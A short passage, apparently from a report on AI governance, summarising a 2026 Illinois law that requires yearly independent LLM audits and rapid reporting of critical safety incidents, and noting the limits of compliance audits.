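Illinois goes further with a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, reported in PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly independent audits begin in 2028, according to Tam. Large developers will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. These reports could give raters a better record of incidents than news stories do, if the state publishes enough of them.

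Tam describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its own policy. It is less likely to catch one that faithfully follows a weak policy, or one that loosened its limits before the audit. Auditors would find those problems only if they could also judge the policy itself.
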